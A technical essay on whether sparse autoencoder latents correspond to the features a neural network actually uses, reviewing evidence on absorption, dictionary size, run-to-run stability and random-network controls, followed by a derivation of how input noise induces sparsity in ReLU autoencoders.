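A better search can improve the codes for a given dictionary, but it can't show that the atoms are features of the network under study. The argument that they are depends on four premises:

1. A layer's activations are sums of feature directions, with few features present at a time.
2. Among the dictionaries that can rebuild the activations, the one with the sparsest codes consists of those directions.
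3. Training finds that dictionary.
4. The rest of the network uses the same directions to compute its output.

An explanation of why a model refused a request needs all four, whereas a classifier built on the latents may not.

### Evidence that features add up

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added a vision network's representation of an elephant to its representation of a pink ball. The sum was close to the network's representation of a picture that contained both. The same was true of photographs of a dog, a cat, and the two together. Over ten further examples, the sum matched the combined picture significantly better than a baseline when they used the network's representations, but not when they used raw pixels, so the network had made the concepts additive.

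Klindt and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify its inputs represents the variables behind the data up to a linear transformation, and sparse coding can then separate those variables. The assumptions include that training reached its global optimum and that the variables can be recovered from the representation, which are hard to verify for a language model.

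### Features with more than one dimension

Some features vary along more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days and months.

A dictionary can represent a circle in more than one way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) explains that an autoencoder may learn a small group of atoms whose combinations cover the whole shape, or many atoms that each cover one part of it. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, four atoms, one in each direction along the two axes, can represent them all with non-negative coefficients, but most days need two atoms. With seven atoms, one per day, each day needs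 only one. Sparse coding therefore favors the seven if the dictionary has room. The list of latents then doesn't show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, and one has to compare the atoms' directions to see the circle.

This is a limit on reading latents one at a time, and grouping them can partly overcome it. The 2024 paper used sparse autoencoders to find the circles. Researchers still dispute whether language models use the whole ring. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests whether activations that seem to lie between two days have moved around the ring or have only been shifted by their context. It replaces the last word of each text with each day of the week in turn, keeping the preceding text unchanged.

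### Latents that are active much of the time

The assumption that few features are present at a time also has exceptions. Many autoencoders have dense latents, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether these are failures of training, using Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents' directions from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of sparser latents, the new autoencoder learned dense latents again. So the activations themselves contain dense signals.

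Some of these signals have an obvious use. Certain dense latents track a token's distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text, which a model needs at every step to predict a full stop. Others promote large sets of tokens with the same first letter.

Most of the densest latents also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Each pair may represent a single signed feature, which a non-negative code needs two latents to represent.

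Other pairs, in the middle layers, are harder to reconcile with fixed feature directions because they seem to follow whichever topics the current text contrasts. One text contrasts casino facts with the search for a buyer, for example, and another contrasts healthcare with a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model's output along these directions and asked a language model which topic the new text had moved towards. For the 11 strongest pairs, the language model rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when guided by examples from the same text, but 53% to 80% when guided by examples from other texts. The directions may have a general meaning that nobody has identified, but their effect fits a meaning that depends on context.

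### Absorption and splitting

Even if activations are sparse sums of features, the dictionary with the sparsest codes may not contain those features. Suppose a layer has a direction g for words that start with L and a perpendicular direction s for lions. The token "lion" then has the activations g + s, and s never occurs without g. The true atoms use two latents for this token. A dictionary that replaces s with (g + s)/√2 uses only one and rebuilds every token just as well. With λ = 0.2, the classical objective for "lion" falls from 0.36 to 0.26, and it doesn't rise for any other word. This is the same kind of reduction as replacing d₁ + d₃ with d₂ in the plane.

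The general latent now responds to most words that start with L but not to "lion". This is feature absorption, the subject of *A is for Absorption* (2024). Absorption matters for monitoring because a latent that seems to be a reliable detector may miss the cases for which the dictionary has a more specific atom.

Absorption may not affect every autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found no evidence of absorption in autoencoders trained on feed-forward layers. They add that the usual test may not suit these layers, because researchers had mostly used it on the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer of a transformer adds its output.

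A larger dictionary can reduce the number of active latents further in the same way. If it has an atom for every common word that starts with L, it no longer needs the general latent for those words, and one feature has split into many. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one atom per input reconstructs every input exactly with a single active latent. This is the local code described in the first section, and it doesn't represent what different inputs have in common. "The sparsest dictionary" is therefore well defined only for a chosen size, and the reconstruction error gives no natural point at which to stop adding atoms.

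In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace similar latents already there, while others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. The researchers also trained an autoencoder on the atoms of another autoencoder. Many of the atoms were combinations of latents found in a smaller dictionary, so even a larger, more complete dictionary does not consist of basic units.

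Leask and colleagues suggest either using other methods to find basic units or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. A later section discusses another proposed remedy, masking during training.

### A sparsity level that is too low

Researchers usually choose the number of active latents by hand. A low number leaves fewer latents to interpret, but it can make the atoms mix features. Suppose two features, f₁ and f₂, lie at right angles, and f₂ is present in half of the inputs that contain f₁, always at strength 1. If the limit leaves room for only one latent with a fixed coefficient, the pure atom f₁ has a squared error of 1 whenever f₂ is present, or 0.5 on average. The mixture f₁ + 0.5f₂ has an error of 0.25 every time, which is half the pure atom's average.

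*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows this effect in artificial data with an average of 11 active features. An autoencoder set to 11 active latents learned the true features exactly. At 5, it mixed features that tended to occur together, and this affected every latent. At 18, it also learned some mixtures, but many latents were still correct. If the mixed features tend not to occur together, the atom for one contains a negative amount of the other.

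Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, and it may differ from one token to the next. These results suggest that setting it too high is safer than setting it too low. They also weaken the case for the common practice of comparing autoencoders by reconstruction error at a small L0, since the mixed atoms had the lower error in the example above.

Vision models show a related problem. In the autoencoders that Mencattini and colleagues examined, the latent for an object often had holes, patches inside the object where it was inactive because other atoms were active instead. One cause they give is that, at a fixed sparsity level, pieces of a concept may reconstruct the activations better than the whole concept does. The other is the assumption, described earlier, that each patch's code is independent of its neighbours'. This assumption does not hold for real activations, since a patch's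 neighbours predicted its activations better than the same number of patches drawn at random from the same image.

### Agreement between training runs

If training finds the one best dictionary, two runs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same atoms, apart from their order. Paulo and Belrose tested this with two autoencoders of 32,768 latents, trained on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order. They paired latents across the two runs to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the two latents' encoder weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder weights did too. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and 30% were shared for autoencoders with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B.

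Even with nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one run had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another run responded to single characters inside longer words. A single run therefore misses features that people could have interpreted. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features a model uses.

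A larger study offers partial support for sparse autoencoders. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent from one run reappeared in the others. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of them, and a tenth in 5% or fewer.

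The unstable latents had less effect on the model. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. The unstable latents mostly responded to punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words.

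Together, the unstable latents covered a part of activation space that other runs covered with different atoms, so their directions were not random. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A plane has no preferred axes, so each run can divide it up differently. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

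The activation function also matters, as these results for the same GPT-2 layer show. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction accounts for.

| Autoencoder | Mean active latents | Explained variance | In at least 95% of runs | In at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical top-k | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
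| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Among sparse autoencoder variants with a similar number of active latents, those that reconstruct best agree least between runs. More training helped, but about 8% of top-k latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. It worked better to pool the latents from several runs, start a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones, and train it briefly. The new dictionary reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder.

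However, different runs can learn the same latent even if it doesn't match a feature the network uses. For example, the absorbed atom for "lion" lowers the objective whatever the starting weights, so every run may learn it.

### When the atoms can be checked

Researchers can compare a dictionary's atoms directly with the true features when the data is artificial. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and L0. When all features were equally common, a top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

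When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, top-k recovered 43% of the features. The other three versions recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so the reconstruction error did not reveal the difference.

This test is hard because the data had only about 100 dimensions, roughly the minimum needed to recover 20 active features out of 3,200. That minimum comes from the same rough estimate that gave 920 dimensions for 100 active features out of a million. But the top-k result shows that recovery was possible in the simpler case.

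Proofs of recovery need restrictive assumptions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a proof that applies when features are extremely sparse and no two feature directions have a positive inner product. The triangle on the clock face satisfies the condition on directions. But a space of n dimensions has room for at most 2n such directions, or two per dimension, while the GPT-2 dictionary described earlier has 22 atoms per dimension.

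### Making the dictionary and the codes repeatable

Nelson and colleagues set aside the question of truth and ask when two runs must agree. They prove that the atoms and codes will be nearly the same, apart from order and sign, under these conditions:

1. The reconstruction error is low for almost every input.
2. For any two inputs in the data, the atoms active in either one are nearly orthogonal as a group.
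3. The atoms occur in varied enough combinations.
4. Within each combination, the coefficients vary enough.

The orthogonality condition is a weaker form of the restricted isometry property. It covers only combinations of atoms that occur in the data, so one can measure it in a trained autoencoder.

Their remedy, the identifiable sparse autoencoder, changes the standard top-k design in two ways. It keeps the k coefficients that are largest in absolute value, so coefficients can be negative and one atom can replace a pair of opposite atoms. It also penalizes overlap among the 2k atoms with the largest pre-activations, by summing each atom's squared inner products with the others and averaging these sums over the group. A second version adds a five-round encoder modelled on learned ISTA.

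Agreement between the codes of two runs was measured as the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either. This was computed for each autoencoder's own codes and for codes that orthogonal matching pursuit found with the same atoms.

| Version | Artificial data, encoder | Artificial data, search | Pythia-160M, encoder | Pythia-160M, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
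| Signed top-k | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| With overlap penalty | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| With penalty and five-round encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

On the artificial data, signed coefficients gave much better atoms, which the five-round encoder could use fully but the one-pass encoder could not. The comparison puts ordinary top-k at a disadvantage, because the true coefficients in these data were both positive and negative, and ordinary top-k can only produce positive ones.

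On Pythia-160M, the five-round encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of training it. Signed top-k had the highest agreement, with a score of 0.63, which means that two runs share roughly 31 of the 40 latents active on each token, compared with 23 for ordinary top-k. The latents of all four versions detected known concepts about equally well, with accuracies between 90.6% and 90.9%.

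### Errors in the objective itself

Better inference and training would remove some of these errors but not others. One way to tell them apart is to suppose that inference always finds the best codes and training always finds the dictionary that minimizes the objective. Any errors that would still remain are caused by the objective itself.

| Error | Would it remain? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption and splitting | Yes | Specific atoms give sparser codes |
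| Features mixed because L0 is too low | Yes | The mixture has a lower error |
| Features that always occur together | Yes | One merged atom fits equally well |
| Circles and planes divided arbitrarily | Yes | Many sets of atoms fit equally well |
| Objects broken into fragments | Often | The loss ignores neighbouring patches |
| Latents active only because atoms overlap | No | A search explains them away |
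| Features missed in the 3,200-feature test | No | The true dictionary has no error at the same average L0 |

Paulo and Belrose attribute disagreement between runs to the many local minima of the loss. Better training could in principle avoid these minima, but the ambiguity within a plane, which also causes disagreement, would remain.

Classical sparse coding has the same faults, so replacing an autoencoder's encoder with FISTA or matching pursuit doesn't remove them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, no objective based only on reconstruction can separate features that always occur together. Fixing these faults requires additional assumptions about what a feature is, such as that neighbouring patches often contain the same object.

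### Random networks and random atoms

A dictionary may also describe the activations well without describing anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they replaced with random numbers. They had a language model explain the latents, then scored the explanations by whether a model could use them to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared scored close to chance.

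This is probably because text is already sparse. A random network still receives a consistent vector for each word, and its layers may preserve enough of the differences between these vectors for an autoencoder to find them. A latent that responds only to the word "serendipitous" is easy to explain, whether or not the network has learned anything about the word.

Heap and colleagues allow that autoencoders may find something in trained networks. In their trained models, latents responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while latents from random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few. The explanation score doesn't capture this difference. They also found a clearer gap between trained and random models when the models were smaller, which fits with *Towards Monosemanticity*, where a one-layer transformer showed such a gap. Gerasimov and colleagues later found that the share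 of latents that reappeared across runs also separates the two cases, as it collapsed on a random GPT-2.

Korznikov and colleagues applied a different control, which kept the language model trained but restricted the autoencoder. In one version, the atoms were random and never changed. In another, they could move, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting directions stayed at 0.8 or more. A third fixed the encoder's weights and trained only its thresholds and the atoms. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, they report these scores for the restricted and ordinary autoencoders:

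| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Explanation score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restricted versions are less random than they sound. A similarity of 0.8 lets an atom turn by up to 37 degrees, so one that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. When the atoms are fixed, the encoder can still learn when to use each of the tens of thousands available. But the results show that good scores on these measures are weak evidence that the directions an autoencoder has learned are the network's features.

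### Changing a latent and observing the model

A more direct test of whether the network uses a direction is to change the activations along it. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models and strengthened it, which produced a chatbot that brought the bridge into every answer. This shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that the model uses it in normal operation, since a large enough change along many directions would affect the output.

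Sun and colleagues provide better evidence for one pair of dense latents, because they used an intervention to test a specific mechanism. The pair lies mostly in a part of activation space that hardly affects which token the model predicts, so its meaning was hard to guess from examples. Its activation was strongly correlated with the entropy of the predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Removing the information along the pair's direction lowered the entropy, and changed it much more than the same intervention did for 50 randomly chosen latents. The effect shrank when Sun and colleagues froze a step that rescales the activations, which suggests that the model uses the direction to adjust its confidence through that step.

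Such evidence covers individual latents rather than a whole dictionary. The broader masking tests by Gerasimov and colleagues show that the stable latents carry information the model depends on, but not that the model handles this information one latent at a time.

### Known and unknown concepts

For many practical tasks, a linear probe is a simpler alternative to a sparse autoencoder. The probe is a linear classifier that detects a concept after being trained on the model's activations for texts with and without it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared the two methods on 113 tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on an autoencoder's latents did not beat those trained directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. *AxBench* (2025) tested 500 concepts, and four simpler methods detected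 them better than the autoencoder did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also both better than strengthening a latent at making the model write about a concept.

In response to these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. The steering result may depend on the setup, since *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines on a version of Gemma 2 9B, according to AxBench's ratings.

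A probe can outperform an autoencoder's latents even if the latents match features the network uses. The probe is trained on labels, and the direction it finds may be one the network never uses. The latents also contain less information than the activations they were computed from. But if a dictionary had a single latent for happy sentiment, that latent should detect happy tweets about as well as a probe. Absorption would explain some of the shortfall.

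Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reply in *Position* that these comparisons, in all of which the researcher names the concept in advance, test the wrong use of autoencoders. They accept that autoencoders may be worse at acting on known concepts, but argue that they are good at discovering unknown ones. Researchers can't use a probe to find out which concepts predict whether readers will click on a headline, because they don't know which probe to train. An autoencoder gives them a list of candidates. Latents found this way include "protests or actions of dissent" in headlines and criticism of inaction in speeches to Congress.

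This defence is strongest where researchers can check the answer against data. A concept that predicts clicks on new headlines is useful even if no network represents it as a single direction, so the hypothesis doesn't depend on the four premises. A claim about how a model adds two numbers or plans a line of verse does depend on them, and each latent used to support it needs an experiment like the one on entropy.

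The defence also requires only that some of the latents be good, but some hopes for interpretability require more. Verifying that a model will never lie, for example, would require a complete list of its features. Smaller dictionaries miss some latents that larger ones find, and some latents appear in only one of nine runs, which gives reason to doubt that an autoencoder can provide such a list.

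## How noise penalises active neurons

Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders produce sparse codes through an added penalty or a limit on the number of active units. Bricken and colleagues used neither, but when they trained an ordinary autoencoder to reconstruct clean inputs from noisy copies, its activations still became sparse. They explain this by how noise affects ReLU units. Noise in the input disturbs an active unit but hardly affects one that is well below its threshold, so each active unit adds to the average error.

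### Averaging the error over the noise

The network has one hidden layer. Its input is x + ε, where x is the clean data and each entry of ε is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance σ². It computes

h = ReLU(W(x + ε) + b), output = Dh + c

and training minimises ‖x − output‖², the squared distance to the clean data. The derivation compares this output with the one the same network would give without noise:

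1. Without noise, unit j has the pre-activation zⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ, where wⱼ is the list of its incoming weights. The network leaves a residual r, the difference between x and the noise-free output.
2. The noise adds wⱼ·ε to the pre-activation. This is a Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation sⱼ = σ‖wⱼ‖.
3. The activation changes by δⱼ = ReLU(zⱼ + wⱼ·ε) − ReLU(zⱼ), the unit's disturbance.
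4. The output changes by Σ δⱼdⱼ, where dⱼ is the unit's atom, so the squared error becomes ‖r − Σ δⱼdⱼ‖².

Multiplying out the square and averaging over the noise, written E[ ], gives

‖r‖² − 2 Σ (r·dⱼ) E[δⱼ] + Σ ‖dⱼ‖² E[δⱼ²] + Σ (dⱼ·dₖ) E[δⱼδₖ]

The last sum covers all pairs of different units and counts each pair twice. ‖r‖² is the error without noise. Bricken and colleagues write the formula for one output at a time and name the three added terms after what they expect each to encourage:

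| Term | Name | Expected effect on biases | Expected effect on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 Σ (r·dⱼ) E[δⱼ] | Activation margin | Keep pre-activations far from zero, on either side | Respond strongly to a few inputs and weakly to the rest |
| Σ ‖dⱼ‖² E[δⱼ²] | Sparsity | Become negative, so that units are usually off | Shrink |
| Σ (dⱼ·dₖ) E[δⱼδₖ] | Specialisation | Become negative, so that fewer units are on together | Differ from those of other active units |

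The formula is exact for any amount of noise. The ReLU matters because it makes the size of the disturbance δⱼ depend on how far the pre-activation is from zero. In a linear hidden layer, δⱼ would be the noise itself, with a mean of zero and an average square of sⱼ² for every input, so the biases would have no effect on any of the three terms.

### The cost of one active unit

Suppose a unit's clean pre-activation z is u standard deviations below zero, so z = −us. The unit stays off unless the noise exceeds |z|, and then it passes on only the excess. If z is the same distance above zero, the unit passes on all of the noise unless the noise is negative enough to switch it off, in which case the activation falls from z to zero.

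Let φ(u) be the standard normal density and Q(u) the probability that a standard normal number is greater than u. Averaging the squared disturbance in the two cases gives

below zero: E[δ²] = s² [(1 + u²)Q(u) − uφ(u)]

above zero: E[δ²] = s² [1 − Q(u) − uφ(u) + u²Q(u)]

The average disturbance has the same formula on both sides:

E[δ] = s [φ(u) − uQ(u)]

It is always positive, because the ReLU cuts off part of the noise's negative side. This table gives the values at several distances from the threshold.

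| Clean pre-activation | Average disturbance E[δ] | Average squared disturbance E[δ²] |
|---|---|---|
| −3s | 0.0004 s | 0.0002 s² |
| −2s | 0.008 s | 0.006 s² |
| −1s | 0.083 s | 0.075 s² |
| 0 | 0.399 s | 0.500 s² |
| 1s | 0.083 s | 0.758 s² |
| 2s | 0.008 s | 0.960 s² |
| 3s | 0.0004 s | 0.998 s² |

Noise causes ten times as much mean squared error in the output of a unit one standard deviation above the threshold as in one the same distance below it. Bricken and colleagues also conclude that the error is always larger for an active unit, but their formula for inactive units has a mistake. It squares all of the noise instead of only the excess over the threshold, which gives 0.40 s² at −1s instead of the correct 0.075 s². Correcting this strengthens their argument, because it raises the ratio of active to inactive error at this distance from about two to ten. Their formulas for the probability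 that noise switches a unit on or off also mistakenly divide by the variance instead of the standard deviation.

Above the threshold, the cost soon levels off. A unit with an activation of 3s costs nearly s², and one with an activation of 30s costs almost exactly the same. An L1 penalty would be ten times as large for the second unit. The sparsity term is therefore close to a weighted count of the active units:

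Σ σ²‖wⱼ‖²‖dⱼ‖², summing over the active units only

The earlier comparison of L0 and L1 used one layer with activations (0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0) and another with six activations of 0.5. The L1 penalty favours the second layer, which has an L1 of 3, compared with 4 for the first. If s is 0.1, every atom has length 1, and the inactive units are well below zero, the sparsity term is about 0.02 for the first layer and 0.06 for the second, so the noise favours the first.

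Bricken and colleagues connect their result to L1, but only "loosely". They compare their sparsity term, a sum of non-negative amounts, one for each unit, to the sum of activations in an L1 penalty. However, the amounts in their sum are squared disturbances, which stop growing once a unit is clearly active. The term therefore resembles L1 only near the threshold, where a higher pre-activation does increase the penalty. Both penalties also depend on the amount of noise, since the penalty on an active unit and the classical penalty coefficient λ = σ²/b are both proportional to σ².

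Noise still causes some shrinkage, through the weights. Consider a unit with no bias whose weights and atom point in the same direction, and which is always well above its threshold. If g = ‖w‖‖d‖ is its overall gain and v² is the average squared strength of its feature, the average error is (1 − g)²v² + g²σ². The best gain is

g = v²/(v² + σ²)

For v = 1, the gain is 0.92 at σ = 0.3 and 0.5 at σ = 1. The same gain applies to every input, so all activations shrink by the same proportion. An L1 penalty instead subtracts a fixed amount, which is a larger proportion of a weak activation than of a strong one.

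A network can't reduce this cost by doubling the length of its atoms and halving its encoder weights, because the product ‖w‖‖d‖ stays the same, although this rescaling does lower an L1 penalty.

### How noise makes a negative bias worthwhile

A single unit can show how noise can favour a negative bias. Suppose its weights and atom both equal a direction d of length 1. The input contains d either at strength 1 or not at all, and σ is 0.3. Without noise, the best bias is zero, which gives a perfect reconstruction in both cases. Any negative bias would make the unit underestimate d's strength when d is present.

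The noise changes this. With a bias of zero, the unit is exactly at its threshold whenever d is absent, so the noise switches it on half the time. A negative bias prevents most of these false activations but causes underestimates. If d is present in 10% of inputs, the average squared error along d has these values:

| Bias | Error without noise | With noise, from inputs without d | With noise, from inputs with d | Total with noise |
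|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0405 | 0.0090 | 0.0495 |
| −0.3 | 0.0090 | 0.0061 | 0.0178 | 0.0239 |
| −0.6 | 0.0360 | 0.0005 | 0.0421 | 0.0426 |

A bias of −0.3 halves the error, and the best value is about −0.27, or 0.9 standard deviations of the noise. The loss has no term that directly rewards inactivity, but staying inactive is the best way for the unit to reject noise when the feature is usually absent.

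If d is present in half of the inputs, the best bias is only about −0.08, because there are fewer false activations to prevent and a negative bias causes underestimates more often. How sparse the unit should be therefore depends on how rare the feature is as well as on the noise, just as classical sparse coding relies on causes being rare. The example holds the weights fixed, but a real network can also change its weights, for example by lengthening the atom to offset the underestimate.

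### The margin term can have either sign

The average disturbance E[δ] is positive and largest at the threshold. Bricken and colleagues conclude that a unit should be far above the threshold when its feature is present and far below it otherwise. Scaling up the weights and bias together doesn't help, because the standard deviation of the noise grows in proportion to the pre-activation. The unit instead has to respond to something that stands out from the noise.

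But the term in the loss is −2(r·d)E[δ], and r·d can be positive or negative. If it is negative, the clean output contains too much of the atom, so the upward shift from the noise increases the error. If it is positive, the output contains too little, and the same shift reduces the error.

The reduction can be larger than all the other costs of the noise. Take the unit from the previous example, with σ = 0.3 again, but give it a bias of −1. When d is present at strength 1, the clean pre-activation is exactly zero, so the unit is off and the residual is all of d. The three relevant amounts are:

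- error without noise: 1
- margin term: −2 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.399 = −0.24
- sparsity term: 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045

The average error with noise is about 0.81, lower than the error without it, because noise sometimes switches on a unit that should already have been on. For this input, moving the pre-activation further below the threshold would increase the error, which is the opposite of what the term's name suggests.

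A positive r·d is fairly common, because negative biases cause underestimates unless longer atoms compensate. The decoder's bias c can also cancel the part of the shift that is the same for every input. So the margin term encourages a wide margin only for some inputs, and its overall effect depends on the particular network's residuals.

The margin and sparsity terms can also conflict, as Bricken and colleagues point out. Raising an active unit from 1s to 3s almost removes the average shift, but it increases the squared disturbance from 0.76 s² to nearly s². The sparsity term therefore does not push active units towards large activations. Only the reconstruction error, or the margin term when r·d is negative, can do that.

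The sparsity term can't be negative, because neither ‖dⱼ‖² nor E[δⱼ²] can be. The sum of the sparsity and specialisation terms can't be negative either, because it equals the average squared length of the disturbance to the output.

### Why copies of a unit do not help

All hidden units receive the same noisy input, so their disturbances are correlated if their weights overlap. When two units are both well above their thresholds,

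E[δⱼδₖ] = σ² (wⱼ·wₖ)

If either unit is well below its threshold, the average is close to zero. The specialisation term multiplies this average by dⱼ·dₖ, the overlap between the two atoms, so it depends on how much the units overlap both in what they respond to and in what they add to the output.

The atoms d₁ and d₂ from the three-atom dictionary have an inner product of 0.5. If two active units have these atoms as their weights, the sparsity term is 2σ² and the specialisation term is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × σ², or 0.5σ². The specialisation term would be zero if the atoms were orthogonal. With all three atoms active, the two terms add up to 4.5σ², compared with 3σ² for three orthogonal atoms.

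A network can't reduce the noise by averaging over copies of a unit, because the copies all receive the same noise. Suppose it replaces one unit with two that have the same weights as the original and atoms half as long. The clean output doesn't change. If the original unit's weights and atom had length 1, the sparsity term falls from σ² to 0.5σ², but the specialisation term rises from zero to 0.5σ², so the total stays the same. If each unit had its own independent noise, the total would halve.

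The term can be negative if two units' atoms have a positive inner product and their incoming weights have a negative one, or the other way round. The noise in one unit then partly cancels the noise in the other. With tied weights, each unit uses its atom as its incoming weights, so the term for two clearly active units is σ² times a squared inner product and can't be negative.

Bricken and colleagues expect the specialisation term to make units respond to different, localised parts of an image, because the noise on each pixel is independent. However, the formula penalises only large overlaps between the weights of units that are active together. Random weights in a high-dimensional space also have small overlaps, and Bricken and colleagues found that ordinary similarity measures did not capture the specialisation they saw in their filters.

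### The older small-noise result

Researchers had analysed training with noisy inputs long before 2023, usually by assuming that the noise is small. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, approximated the network's output near each clean input by a Taylor series. For a network with one input x, one output y(x) and a target t, the averaged squared error is approximately

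(y − t)² + σ² [ (y′)² + (y − t)y″ ]

where y′ and y″ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the input. (Bishop's formula has an extra factor of ½ before the second-derivative part, an apparent slip that doesn't affect his conclusion.)

The y″ term can be positive or negative, like the margin term. Bishop showed that it disappears at the minimum, to the order of his approximation. A sufficiently flexible network will output the average target for each input, apart from an error proportional to σ². Averaged over the targets, y − t is then also proportional to σ², so the whole y″ term is proportional to σ⁴. The remaining term penalises (y′)², which discourages the output from changing quickly with the input.

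With many inputs and outputs, the first derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian, J. Its entry in row i and column k is the rate at which output i changes with input k. The penalty becomes σ²‖J‖², where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries (the squared Frobenius norm). Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended this to noise added at every layer. For half the squared error, the main part of their penalty is

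½ Σ σₖ²‖Jₖ‖², summing over the layers with noise

where σₖ² is the variance of the noise at layer k and Jₖ contains the rates at which the outputs change with that layer's activations.

For a one-layer ReLU autoencoder, J is the sum of dⱼwⱼᵀ over the active units. Writing out its squared norm gives

σ²‖J‖² = σ² Σ (dⱼ·dₖ)(wⱼ·wₖ), summing over all pairs of active units, including each unit with itself

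When every pre-activation is many standard deviations from zero, the margin term vanishes, and the sparsity and specialisation terms add up to the small-noise result. The small-noise and three-term results therefore agree except for inputs that leave some unit close to its threshold.

### Why the Jacobian penalty does not move the biases

Inputs near a threshold matter most for learning sparsity. The bias of a ReLU unit affects the Jacobian only by determining whether the unit is active. If the pre-activation is 0.4, lowering the bias by 0.1 leaves the unit active and the Jacobian unchanged. Lowering it by 0.5 switches the unit off, and the penalty drops in a single jump. The penalty's gradient with respect to the bias is zero on both sides of the jump, so gradient descent on this penalty does not change the bias, even when fewer active units would lower the penalty.

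Noise of finite size turns the jump into a slope. If the bias rises slightly, the average squared disturbance increases at the rate

2s [φ(u) − uQ(u)] for a unit below zero, and 2suQ(u) for a unit above zero

The rate is 0.17s for a unit one standard deviation below the threshold, 0.32s for a unit one standard deviation above it, and only 0.008s for a unit three standard deviations above it. None of these rates is negative, so the sparsity term always pushes the bias down or barely changes it. Its effect is strongest for units that the noise can plausibly switch on or off. It has little effect on a unit far above its threshold for every input, because no small change in the bias would stop such a unit from passing on the noise.

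The margin term changes in a similar way. The slope of the ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and its second derivative is zero everywhere else, so in Bishop's formula the average shift would be concentrated at the threshold. Finite noise spreads the shift across a region a few standard deviations wide, but the total over all pre-activations is still s²/2.

This resolves an apparent conflict in the 2023 paper. In an appendix, Bricken and colleagues use the Jacobian to argue that a network should move its pre-activations to where the activation function is flat, but they also report that training with the Jacobian penalty instead of noise did not produce sparsity. The penalty is lower when more units are off, but with a ReLU its gradient doesn't push the biases towards values that turn units off.

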